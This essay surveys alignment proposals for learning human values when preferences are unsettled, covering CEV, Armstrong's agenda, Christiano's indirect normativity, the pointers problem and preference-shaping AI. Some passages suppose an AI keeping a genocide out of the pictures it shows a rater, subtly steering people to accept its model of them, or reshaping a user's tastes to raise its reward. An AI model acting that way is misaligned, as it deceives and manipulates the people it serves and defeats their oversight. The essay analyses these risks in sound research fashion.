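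Extrapolation cannot supply the first definition of a concept. Yudkowsky writes, "You cannot ask what definition of flongy you would choose if you were flongier," because "flongy" is a made-up word and you don't know what becoming flongier would involve. But you can ask how you would define "wisdom" if you knew more and thought faster. You can then ask how that wiser version of you would define it, and repeat.

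This avoids a circular definition of wisdom only if "knew more" already has a clear enough meaning. If the AI can't tell which of Ruth's states are beliefs, "knew more" is not much clearer to it than "flongier". Simulation can help, because programmers could start from clear cases, such as a truthful doctor answering her questions, though they would be relying on their own judgement about which cases are clear.

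Even with a reasonable start, the final definition may depend on the first one. Let *w* be the weight that the AI gives to Ruth's considered views, with the remaining 1 − *w* given to her immediate wants. The AI extrapolates her using this weight, then asks her what the weight should be. Suppose that she always moves it halfway towards 0.8:

new *w* = (*w* + 0.8) / 2

If the AI starts at 0.4, the weights become 0.6, 0.7, 0.75 and so on. If it starts at 0.6, they become 0.7, 0.75 and so on. Both sequences approach 0.8, so the programmers' first guess makes no difference in the end.

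But Ruth might instead approve of whatever process produced her. A more reflective Ruth would ask for more reflection, and a more impulsive one would ask for less. A simple formula for this is

new *w* = *w*² / (*w*² + (1 − *w*)²)

If the weight on Ruth's considered views starts at 0.6, it rises to 0.69, 0.84 and then 0.96, and approaches 1, so she ends up guided only by those views. If it starts at 0.4, it falls to 0.31, 0.16 and then 0.04, and approaches 0, so she ends up guided only by her immediate wants. She approves of the result in both cases.

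These formulas are only illustrations, and nobody knows which is closer to how people would respond. Yudkowsky acknowledges that different starting definitions might lead to different stable results, but he does not mind as long as each result is a good place to live. A commenter on Kruel's post similarly suggested that there may be infinitely many utopias in which people would be content, comparing them to a paradise humans might design for dogs. Another commenter warned that not complaining about something afterwards is different from willingly choosing it.

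If several results are acceptable, CEV does not need to find a unique one, but it still needs a way to exclude the bad ones. The approval of the people it produces is not enough. The Last Judge is meant to help by looking at the outcome and deciding whether to stop the AI. But Yudkowsky expects that even a good future would contain something horrifying to people today, just as the year 2000 would have horrified many Americans in 1800. The judge would have to decide which shocks to ignore, using the same sort of unextrapolated values that CEV was supposed to improve.

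### When an instability stays small

We can test whether an instability matters by changing the arbitrary part of the calculation and seeing whether the AI would act differently. Suppose it asked Ruth about safety in another way and concluded that she values an hour of life at £5 instead of £3. Then 18 minutes would be worth £1.50, each cigarette would cost her £2.25 in money and health, and she would smoke five a day instead of eleven. The exact number is unreliable, but in either case she would smoke less than she does now. The AI could reasonably tell her the facts and let her decide how far to cut down.

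Fred's diamond and the household's energy bill are safer examples, because nearly any account of what these people want leads to the same action. There may be no fact about which food Joe prefers, but this does little harm if the AI can let him choose his own lunch. The instability in these cases affects only a price or a minor choice, not the rest of the person's volition.

The choice between Ruth's craving and her considered view is more serious, because the AI would supply cigarettes if it followed the craving and help her to stop if it followed the considered view. Learning more about smoking might not bring the two closer together. If a person has no settled view about which kind of desire should count, she does not have one volition for the AI to find. The AI could still help her in other ways, such as giving her accurate information.

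Small instabilities can also add up over a long extrapolation. Suppose growing up involves 50 independent decisions, each with a 95% chance of turning out the same however the AI sets up the simulation. The chance that all 50 turn out the same is then 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. Real development may be more stable, because later experience can correct earlier accidents. But as Yudkowsky points out, a decision about what sort of person to become can also affect everything that follows.

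Extrapolation is therefore most secure over short distances, where people would readily accept the result if someone explained it to them. Yudkowsky thinks that people helping their friends should not usually go any further. He says that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should defer to him. CEV is meant to go much further and discover moral errors that future generations might see as we see slavery. These long extrapolations are the most likely to depend on choices that nothing in the person determines.

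## Proposals for learning values without a settled concept of preference

When nothing in a person determines how to extrapolate her preferences, somebody else has to decide. Some researchers accept this and have designed methods that make the decision explicit. Others want AI to aim at something other than preferences.

### Combining partial preferences

Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Mindermann that behaviour alone cannot reveal what someone wants, set out a research agenda in 2019 for learning it by other means. He starts from "partial preferences", comparisons a person makes while thinking about only a small part of the world. Examples include wanting to be rich rather than poor and not wanting to walk down an alley in case there are muggers. In *Partial preferences and models*, he considers someone deciding whether to run or walk. She might think about her health, her tiredness and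 how she will look to other people, or only about getting home in time to meet a friend. She has a preference about those things with everything else held constant, and doesn't need a view about the rest of the universe.

These comparisons happen in a person's thoughts, so the proof about behaviour does not cover them. Armstrong accepts that counting them as her preferences is still an assumption, and that nothing in the world forces us to make it. The method then has five steps:

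1. The AI works out how the person would answer many short questions about what she prefers, and how strongly. The questions have to be brief and fairly ordinary, because asking can create a preference.
2. It works out what her thoughts refer to by finding which features of the world they vary with.
3. It groups similar comparisons and extends each group to situations she has never considered. A fear of muggers might become a general dislike of violence and theft.
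4. It adjusts the strength, or weight, of each preference using her preferences about preferences, such as a wish to be more generous.
5. It adds up the weighted preferences to produce one utility function for this person at this time.

Suppose that for Ruth, the smoker from the previous section, wanting a cigarette has a weight of 5 and wanting to stay healthy for her children has a weight of 4. She also wishes that cravings had less control over her. If this wish has a weight of 2, it reduces the weight of the craving from 5 to 3.

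| | Weight of the craving | Weight of health | Total for smoking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before counting her wish | 5 | 4 | +1 |
| Wish has a weight of 2 | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| Wish has a weight of 0.5 | 4.5 | 4 | +0.5 |

The AI would help her stop smoking in the second case and bring her cigarettes in the third. If she cares less about controlling her cravings when she is out with friends, the result could depend on whether she was with them when the AI asked.

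Armstrong works through a longer example in *Full toy model for preference learning*. A robot sorts blue eggs and red cubes from a conveyor belt into bins, and has a jumble of preferences about where each object should be. One is that moving any object a step to the right along the belt is bad. But the robot has no preference between a blue egg on the belt and one anywhere else, so the method needs a rule for comparing them. It gives the belt, on average, the same value as everywhere else. If each step to the right loses 1 point and the belt has four squares, their values from left to right are 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. The robot would now gain by putting an egg at the left end of the belt, which it never wanted to do.

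Armstrong agrees that these values are odd. His robot has a second-order preference that only the bins should matter, which removes the odd values. But he gave the robot that preference himself. Most people have no opinion about the side effects of a method they have never heard of, so similar oddities could remain in their case.

The agenda also relies on the distinction between belief and desire. If a man wants to date someone because he wrongly thinks it would make him happy and respected, the AI is supposed to keep his desire for happiness and respect but discourage the relationship. To do this, it must recognise that he wanted the relationship only as a means to happiness and respect.

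Armstrong describes the utility function as something the AI constructs and does not claim that it already existed in the person. One reader of the agenda concluded that once we have chosen a method and a model of the person, there are no further "actual preferences" to check the answer against. Armstrong hopes that the many arbitrary choices in the construction won't matter much, because a strong preference such as "don't kill everyone" should survive any reasonable way of combining preferences.

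He also expects people to object when a machine tells them what they really prefer. He suggests involving them in the construction, but adds that if the result is fairly safe, we might want the AI to subtly steer them towards accepting it. Such steering would make their later agreement worthless as evidence that the AI had got their values right.

### Looking below preference

If preferences only summarise what people do, perhaps an AI should study whatever produces them. *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1* (Worley, 2020) defines values as the inputs to a person's decision-making process. On this account, preferences are regularities we notice in the resulting actions, so they mostly come after decisions rather than causing them. Worley makes an exception for people who notice their own preferences and take them into account.

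Worley's best guess is that these inputs consist of valence, the positive or negative quality of a mental state. In an earlier post, *Values, Valence, and Alignment*, he credits the philosopher Peter Carruthers with making much of the case that value depends on valence. He suggests modelling valence as the brain's attempt to reduce errors in its predictions. An AI would therefore use data about the brain to work out how valence leads to decisions, and produce a model that predicts a person's preferences, including ones she has never had a chance to show.

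In the comments, Charlie Steiner agreed that the brain may well use valence as a single scale for rating decisions, but denied that this makes valence the same as human values. By "values", people mean things like tastes, intentions and ideals, and we can describe those only at a higher level than the one Worley studies. He thought an AI should look to this higher level for what to learn.

He also argued that Worley's account still depends on interpretation. Physics includes events, but an event counts as somebody's action only if she could have done something else, and the idea that she could have is part of our description of her as an agent. Even finding a "decision process" in the brain requires us to choose a level of description at which there is one.

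Steiner's objection seems right about Worley's definition. Joe takes whichever of cake and fruit the cafeteria displays more prominently, so lighting and shelf height are among the inputs to his decision. If every input to a decision is a value, Joe values shelf height. To exclude shelf height, we would have to say which inputs express what he cares about, and that was the question we began with.

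Worley replied that he thought neither neuroscience nor the higher level was enough by itself. In another exchange, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubted that modelling the source of a thing is easier than modelling the thing itself, since he finds people much easier to understand than evolution. Worley agreed that modelling the source is harder, but he is pursuing it because he expects the easier methods to fail.

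### Letting a simulated person decide

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "indirect normativity" to mean specifying a way to arrive at a goal instead of specifying the goal. Paul Christiano turned this idea into a precise definition in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), to try to avoid putting any theory of preference into the machine.

The inputs are data about one person's brain, and a mathematical description of a simulated environment in which she can think for as long as she likes with the help of a powerful computer. The data define a simulation of the person, who considers what would be good and eventually reports her conclusion. This report is the utility function, and the AI's goal is to maximise it. In *Indirect decision theory*, the same idea appears as a formula for the utility of a possible world *w*:

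*U*(*w*) = how good I would judge *w* to be, after an idealised process of reflection

The AI would reason about what the simulation's result would be instead of running it, since running it could take longer than the age of the universe. Similarly, we can be confident that a sensible person who thought for a thousand years would not recommend boiling the oceans, even if we can't guess what she would recommend.

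The person uses whatever concepts she finds helpful and can replace them if she finds better ones. Nobody has to sort her mind into beliefs and desires. She has plenty of time to notice if "preference" turns out to be a confused idea.

Yet the formula still includes the words "idealised" and "judge". The programmers have to decide what the environment contains and when the person has finished. Christiano hoped that deliberation would go on long enough to converge, but its result might depend on where it started, as with Ruth's weights. Rosati's objection to full information also applies, because a thousand years alone with a computer could change someone so much that her earlier self would not have trusted her judgement.

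Christiano did not think his proposal was an adequate solution. He claimed only that it was the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences. He later worried that an AI might become able to gain power before it could reason reliably about such an abstract definition.

### Valuing things in one's own picture of the world

Even if a person's preferences were perfectly definite, an AI could misread them when the person lacked relevant information. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth imagines an AI that shows him pictures of possible worlds and asks him to rank them. In some of these worlds, there is a genocide in a country that seldom appears in the news. If the pictures don't show it, he ranks those worlds as highly as the others.

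Suppose he gives a peaceful world 10 points, and a world with a genocide 0 points if he notices the genocide and 10 if he doesn't. If he notices one time in ten, worlds with a genocide average 9 points. An AI could raise the average to 10 either by preventing the genocide or by keeping it out of the pictures, and the scores give it no reason to prefer prevention.

The obvious remedy is to have the AI care about the real world instead of Wentworth's impression of it. But what he values is not a list of atoms or of signals reaching his eyes. He values people, trees and happiness, which he infers from what he sees. Statisticians call such inferred quantities latent variables. If *Z* stands for the latent variables in his picture of the world, he acts to maximise

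E[*u*(*Z*)]

where both *Z* and the average come from his own picture. The AI's picture is different and probably much better. If it uses his, it will make his mistakes about what actions lead to. If it uses its own, *Z* may not be in it.

Some of these variables may not correspond to anything real. Wentworth's example is the happiness of ghosts, which raises the same problem as the earlier example of the dead father's soul. Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead of pictures doesn't help much, since an action may not fit into their picture at all. Medieval philosophers, for instance, could not have ranked proposals for genetic engineering.

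A solution to the pointers problem would take a person's picture of the world and identify which things in reality, if any, her concepts refer to. The AI could then apply her utility function to those things. Wentworth assumes that she has such a function to show that identifying them would be hard even if the problems with preference were solved. His argument therefore adds a further difficulty without solving those problems.

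### Concepts that different minds might share

Wentworth thinks some concepts will be easier to translate than others. Trees resemble each other in so many ways that looking at one tells you a good deal about the rest, and aliens who had never heard the word "tree" would also find it useful to notice this. More generally, the natural abstraction hypothesis holds that the structure of the world makes certain concepts useful, so very different minds will arrive at roughly the same ones.

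A gas is a more exact example. It might contain 10²³ molecules, each with its own position and speed, but collisions soon scramble these details. You can predict the gas's pressure from a few overall quantities, such as its temperature and volume, so any mind that wants to predict gases without tracking every molecule has a reason to use them. If human happiness is like temperature in this respect, an AI might find the concept for itself, and we would only have to tell it which of its concepts we meant.

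Early image recognition systems provide some evidence against this. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed such systems a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant. People said it was a cat, while the systems tended to say it was an elephant. The systems had learned to sort ordinary photographs correctly using a different concept from ours. But in 2023, Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues at Google reported that a much larger model classified pictures of this kind by shape 87% of the time, compared with about 96% for people. The hypothesis would predict this result if more capable systems move towards the same concepts.

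Minyoung Huh and colleagues found something similar in 2024 when they compared language models with models trained on images. The better a language model was, the more closely its pattern of which things are alike matched that of the image models. But the match reached only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and they left open whether the gap was noise or a real difference. In 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues translated between the internal codes of different text models without any matched examples, which would hardly be possible if the codes had nothing in common.

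These models all learned from human writing or photographs, so the concepts they share may have come from people. That overlap would still be useful for an AI that learned in the same way, but it is weak evidence about minds in general. Results on truth directions up to 2026 are also mixed, since a direction that works for simple facts can fail on harder statements.

There is less reason for optimism about values than about trees. Armstrong gives the example of a preference for "natural" products, a word people associate with "healthy", "traditional" and "non-polluting". An AI could learn exactly how people use the word and still be unable to decide how to treat a laboratory-grown food that is healthy and clean but not traditional. In the sorting example, his robot encounters a purple object with twenty flat faces, halfway between red and blue and nearly round. It classifies the object as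 a cube because it looks for sharp edges. A robot that gave more weight to roundness would classify it as an egg, and neither would be wrong.

An AI that shares our concepts must also aim at the right one. It may have one concept for people being happy and another for people saying they are happy, and an imprecise training signal could lead it to aim at the second.

### Standards for a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) proposes that AI should stop aiming at preferences altogether. It argues that preferences leave out much of what people mean by their values. A record that someone preferred one reply to another does not show that she found it kind, or that she thought the other was cowardly. Words like "kind" and "cowardly" both describe and judge, and a number assigned to each reply preserves only the judgement.

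They also object that some values may be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them. A student might be unable to decide between medicine and music, yet think neither is better. If she considered them exactly equal, an extra £100 a year for doctors would make her choose medicine. It probably wouldn't, so no pair of utilities fits her attitude. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do not regard this as a defect for the AI to correct, because they think a rational agent need not maximise expected utility.

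Their alternative is for an AI to follow the standards suited to its social role, as we expect a doctor or a librarian to. The people affected would negotiate these standards. Preferences would still be useful data for learning the standards, but satisfying preferences would no longer be the AI's goal. If a rater gives high marks to flattery, a preference-based system learns that this person likes flattery. A role-based system could instead treat the rating as evidence about how a good assistant should answer, and discount it if people generally agree that assistants should be honest.

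This would make Ruth's case much easier. A good pharmacist tells a smoker the risks, offers help with stopping and doesn't hide her cigarettes, all without deciding whether her craving or her considered view reflects who she really is. But many professional standards refer to what people want. Doctors must obtain consent, and carers must respect the wishes of the people they look after. An AI in these roles would still have to interpret a patient who asked for one thing in the morning and another in the evening, though it could often follow the procedures that human carers already use.

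Roles also give less guidance to an AI with no human counterpart. Pharmacists have established standards, but no such standards exist for a superintelligence deciding what humanity would want after centuries of growth. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a different aim for AI that does not require working out what humanity would want, so they leave that question unanswered.

### When the AI can change what people want

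The methods so far all learn from the person, but an AI that someone uses every day may also change her. Micah Carroll led a project on AI that can influence the preferences it is trying to satisfy. According to *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), Carroll and colleagues make the person's current reward function part of the situation that the AI acts on, so the AI's actions can change both the world and the standard for judging it.

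Suppose Anna usually reads a novel for an hour in the evening, and an app could get her to watch short videos instead. After a few months of this, her tastes would change.

| Anna's tastes | An hour with a novel | An hour of videos |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 6 | 4 |
| After months of videos | 2 | 9 |

The app should leave her alone if it goes by her present tastes, but get her watching as soon as possible if it goes by her later ones. If it adds up her enjoyment at each moment, it will also change her tastes, since 9 points an evening is more than 6.

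Carroll and colleagues show that existing methods already implicitly favour a person's preferences at some stages over others. Inferring rewards from demonstrations favours people's early preferences. Training on human ratings favours those they have after the interaction, and recommendation systems favour immediate engagement. An app can learn from the data what Anna will enjoy at each stage, but not which stage should count.

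Kanwal and Tran considered a cautious rule that accepts an action only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every reward function the person might have. Under this rule, the app could not push videos, because Anna's present tastes rate them below reading. It also could not offer piano lessons that are worth 5 points an hour to her now and 10 once she can play. Doing nothing always passes, so they expect the rule to recommend it in most real cases.

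Some evidence suggests the problem is real. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment in which Facebook adjusted the news feeds of 689,003 people, which shifted the emotions they expressed in their own posts. The shift was tiny, though, and a change in the words people use doesn't show that what they want has changed. Kanwal and Tran also review evidence that making a choice is most likely to change people's preferences when those preferences are weak or uncertain. An AI may therefore influence people most when they have the least definite preferences for it to respect.

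### Governing how preferences form

Kanwal and Tran conclude that we should judge an AI by how it affects the way people's preferences develop. They assume that preferences come in layers, change over time and form partly through interaction, all of which fits the choice experiments. The layers are short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. The upper layers seem more stable. Surveys in many cultures, for example, find that people organise their values around a few common themes such as security, achievement and benevolence.

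The inputs to their method are a person's behaviour, feedback and language. From these, the AI estimates her preferences θ and beliefs *b* at each time *t*. It then predicts how both will change:

(*x*ₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁, *b*ₜ₊₁) ~ P(· | *x*ₜ, θₜ, *b*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *m*ₜ)

Here *x* is the state of the world, *a* is the AI's action and *m* is the way it presents things, such as the order of a menu. The formula says that all of these together determine the probabilities of what comes next. The output is a policy that tries to improve the person's well-being within five constraints:

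- **Inner coherence:** the AI should not create too much conflict between the layers.
- **Reflective endorsement:** the person should not regret the result when she looks back.
- **Bounded influence:** her preferences should not move too far from where they would have gone otherwise.
- **Epistemic integrity:** her factual errors should not increase.
- **Empowerment:** the less certain the AI is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

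The AI could satisfy some of these constraints in unwelcome ways. It could make Ruth more coherent by helping her stop smoking or by persuading her not to worry about her health. It could also ensure she has no regrets by changing her until she approves, because the constraint uses her preferences at the end of the period.

Bounded influence is supposed to prevent this. Suppose we measure how much Ruth cares about her health from 0 to 1, and that without the AI she would stay at 0.4. If the AI raises this by 0.05 a month for six months, the monthly gaps are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30, which add up to 1.05. A limit of 1 would forbid this and a limit of 2 would allow it. But the total would be the same if the AI made her care less about her health at the same speed, because it counts only the size of each gap. To tell the two cases apart, the AI has to know which change is an improvement.

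Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that leaving people alone is a poor standard of comparison in cases such as addiction, where intervening may be necessary to protect someone's agency. They call their proposal a starting point and leave open how to define the layers, measure the conflicts and set the limits.

Another problem, which they don't emphasise, is that the formula treats θ and *b* as separate quantities, although the football fan's bets were not enough to separate them. An AI that got the division wrong could mistake a change in Ruth's values for the correction of a factual error. The procedure also aims at her "true experienced well-being", which includes both flourishing and the satisfaction of her preferences. How much weight each deserves is at least as controversial as what a preference is.

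### Endorsement, agency and norms

These proposals rely less on preference than CEV does, but they replace it with concepts that need defining too.

Endorsement is easier to obtain than a utility function because we can ask people for it, and they can answer with a statement such as "I'm glad I stopped smoking". But people can endorse a thing under one description and reject it under another, and participants in the choice blindness experiments defended opinions they had never expressed. What people endorse also depends on when we ask. If Armstrong gives weight to Ruth's second-order wishes today, Christiano to her judgement after a thousand years, and Kanwal and Tran to her view at the end of the period, they may reach three different answers.

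Empowerment, one part of agency, has an exact definition. Researchers measure it by how much information a person's actions carry about what happens next. If she can choose among four doors that reliably lead to four different rooms, her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If two of the doors lead to the same room, she can reach only three rooms, and her empowerment falls to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits.

This definition of freedom doesn't depend on what people want, which makes it attractive when their wants are unclear. But it counts all outcomes equally. A choice among a thousand shades of white paint gives about 10 bits, while a choice between staying in a marriage and leaving it gives 1 bit. Most people would consider the second choice more important to their freedom. We could count all the shades as one outcome, but our reason would be that nobody cares much about the difference, which is a fact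 about preferences.

Norms are probably the easiest of the three to study, because much of the evidence is public. Professions publish codes, colleagues criticise each other, and courts explain their decisions. Two observers who disagree about what pharmacists ought to do can look at the same records, but they could not both inspect Ruth's considered view. However, codes are vague and people often break them. An AI that watched drivers on a motorway might infer that the norm is to exceed the speed limit slightly. It would have to decide whether slight speeding was the norm or a common violation of the norm, much as it had to decide whether Anna's cake was a preference or a lapse.

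So all of these concepts require some interpretation, but they differ in how settled a person's attitudes must be. A standard for pharmacists can work even if Ruth has no definite preference about smoking, while a method based on her endorsement needs her to have a reasonably settled view when somebody asks.

### Good enough to use

Defenders of preference-based learning can reply that their approach does not require preferences to be natural kinds, meaning categories that exist in nature however we describe it, as gold does. Chairs are not a natural kind, and no exact boundary separates them from stools, but a robot can still learn to bring people chairs. Similarly, an AI might learn enough about what people want to be useful, however philosophers define "preference".

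Armstrong makes a version of this argument for his own method. His example is an AI that ends all meaningful human contact because people dislike pain and relationships can be painful. We can easily see that hardly anyone wants this, and a very intelligent AI with even a rough model of our preferences should see it too. The model could be wrong about thousands of small trade-offs and still rule out disasters of this kind.

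*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* adds a reason to expect such models to generalise from a small sample of behaviour: people often value one thing because it leads to another. If an AI learns that someone wants to be healthy and knows that exercise improves health, it can predict that she will see some value in exercise, even if it has never seen her exercise.

The reply is convincing for many ordinary purposes. The model behind Google Maps improved people's routes without a settled definition of preference, and Kanwal and Tran agree that systems with little influence may need only a simple model of their users. Shah told Worley that he trusts his friends without a precise theory of their values. He relies on his general knowledge of people as well as his friends' behaviour, and would want comparable evidence about how an AI had been trained.

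Worley was not reassured. He thought friends are safe partly because they are not very good at getting what they aim for, which limits the damage their misunderstandings do. His worry is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure that tracks a goal well tends to stop doing so once someone tries hard to optimize the measure. Shah replied that Worley had asserted this more than argued for it.

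To see when the worry applies, suppose that a person gets a value of 10*h* − *h*² from spending *h* hours a day with other people, and that an AI has observed her only on days when she spent between one and three hours with them.

| Hours of company | Actual value | AI's estimate (6*h* + 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 21 | 22 |
| 10 | 0 | 64 |
| 16 | −96 | 100 |

The estimate is never off by more than 1 in the range the AI has seen. If the AI can only suggest plans within that range, it will recommend three hours, which is the best choice there. If it can rearrange her whole life, it will fill all sixteen of her waking hours with company and wrongly predict that she will be delighted.

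The AI could avoid this mistake by being less confident about days unlike those it has observed, and by asking her before trying one. Armstrong's method takes a similar precaution by giving less weight to preferences about extreme situations. This precaution would keep an assistant close to the life the person already knows. CEV is meant to go much further from that life, where the AI could not check its estimate by asking her because she would not yet have a settled answer.
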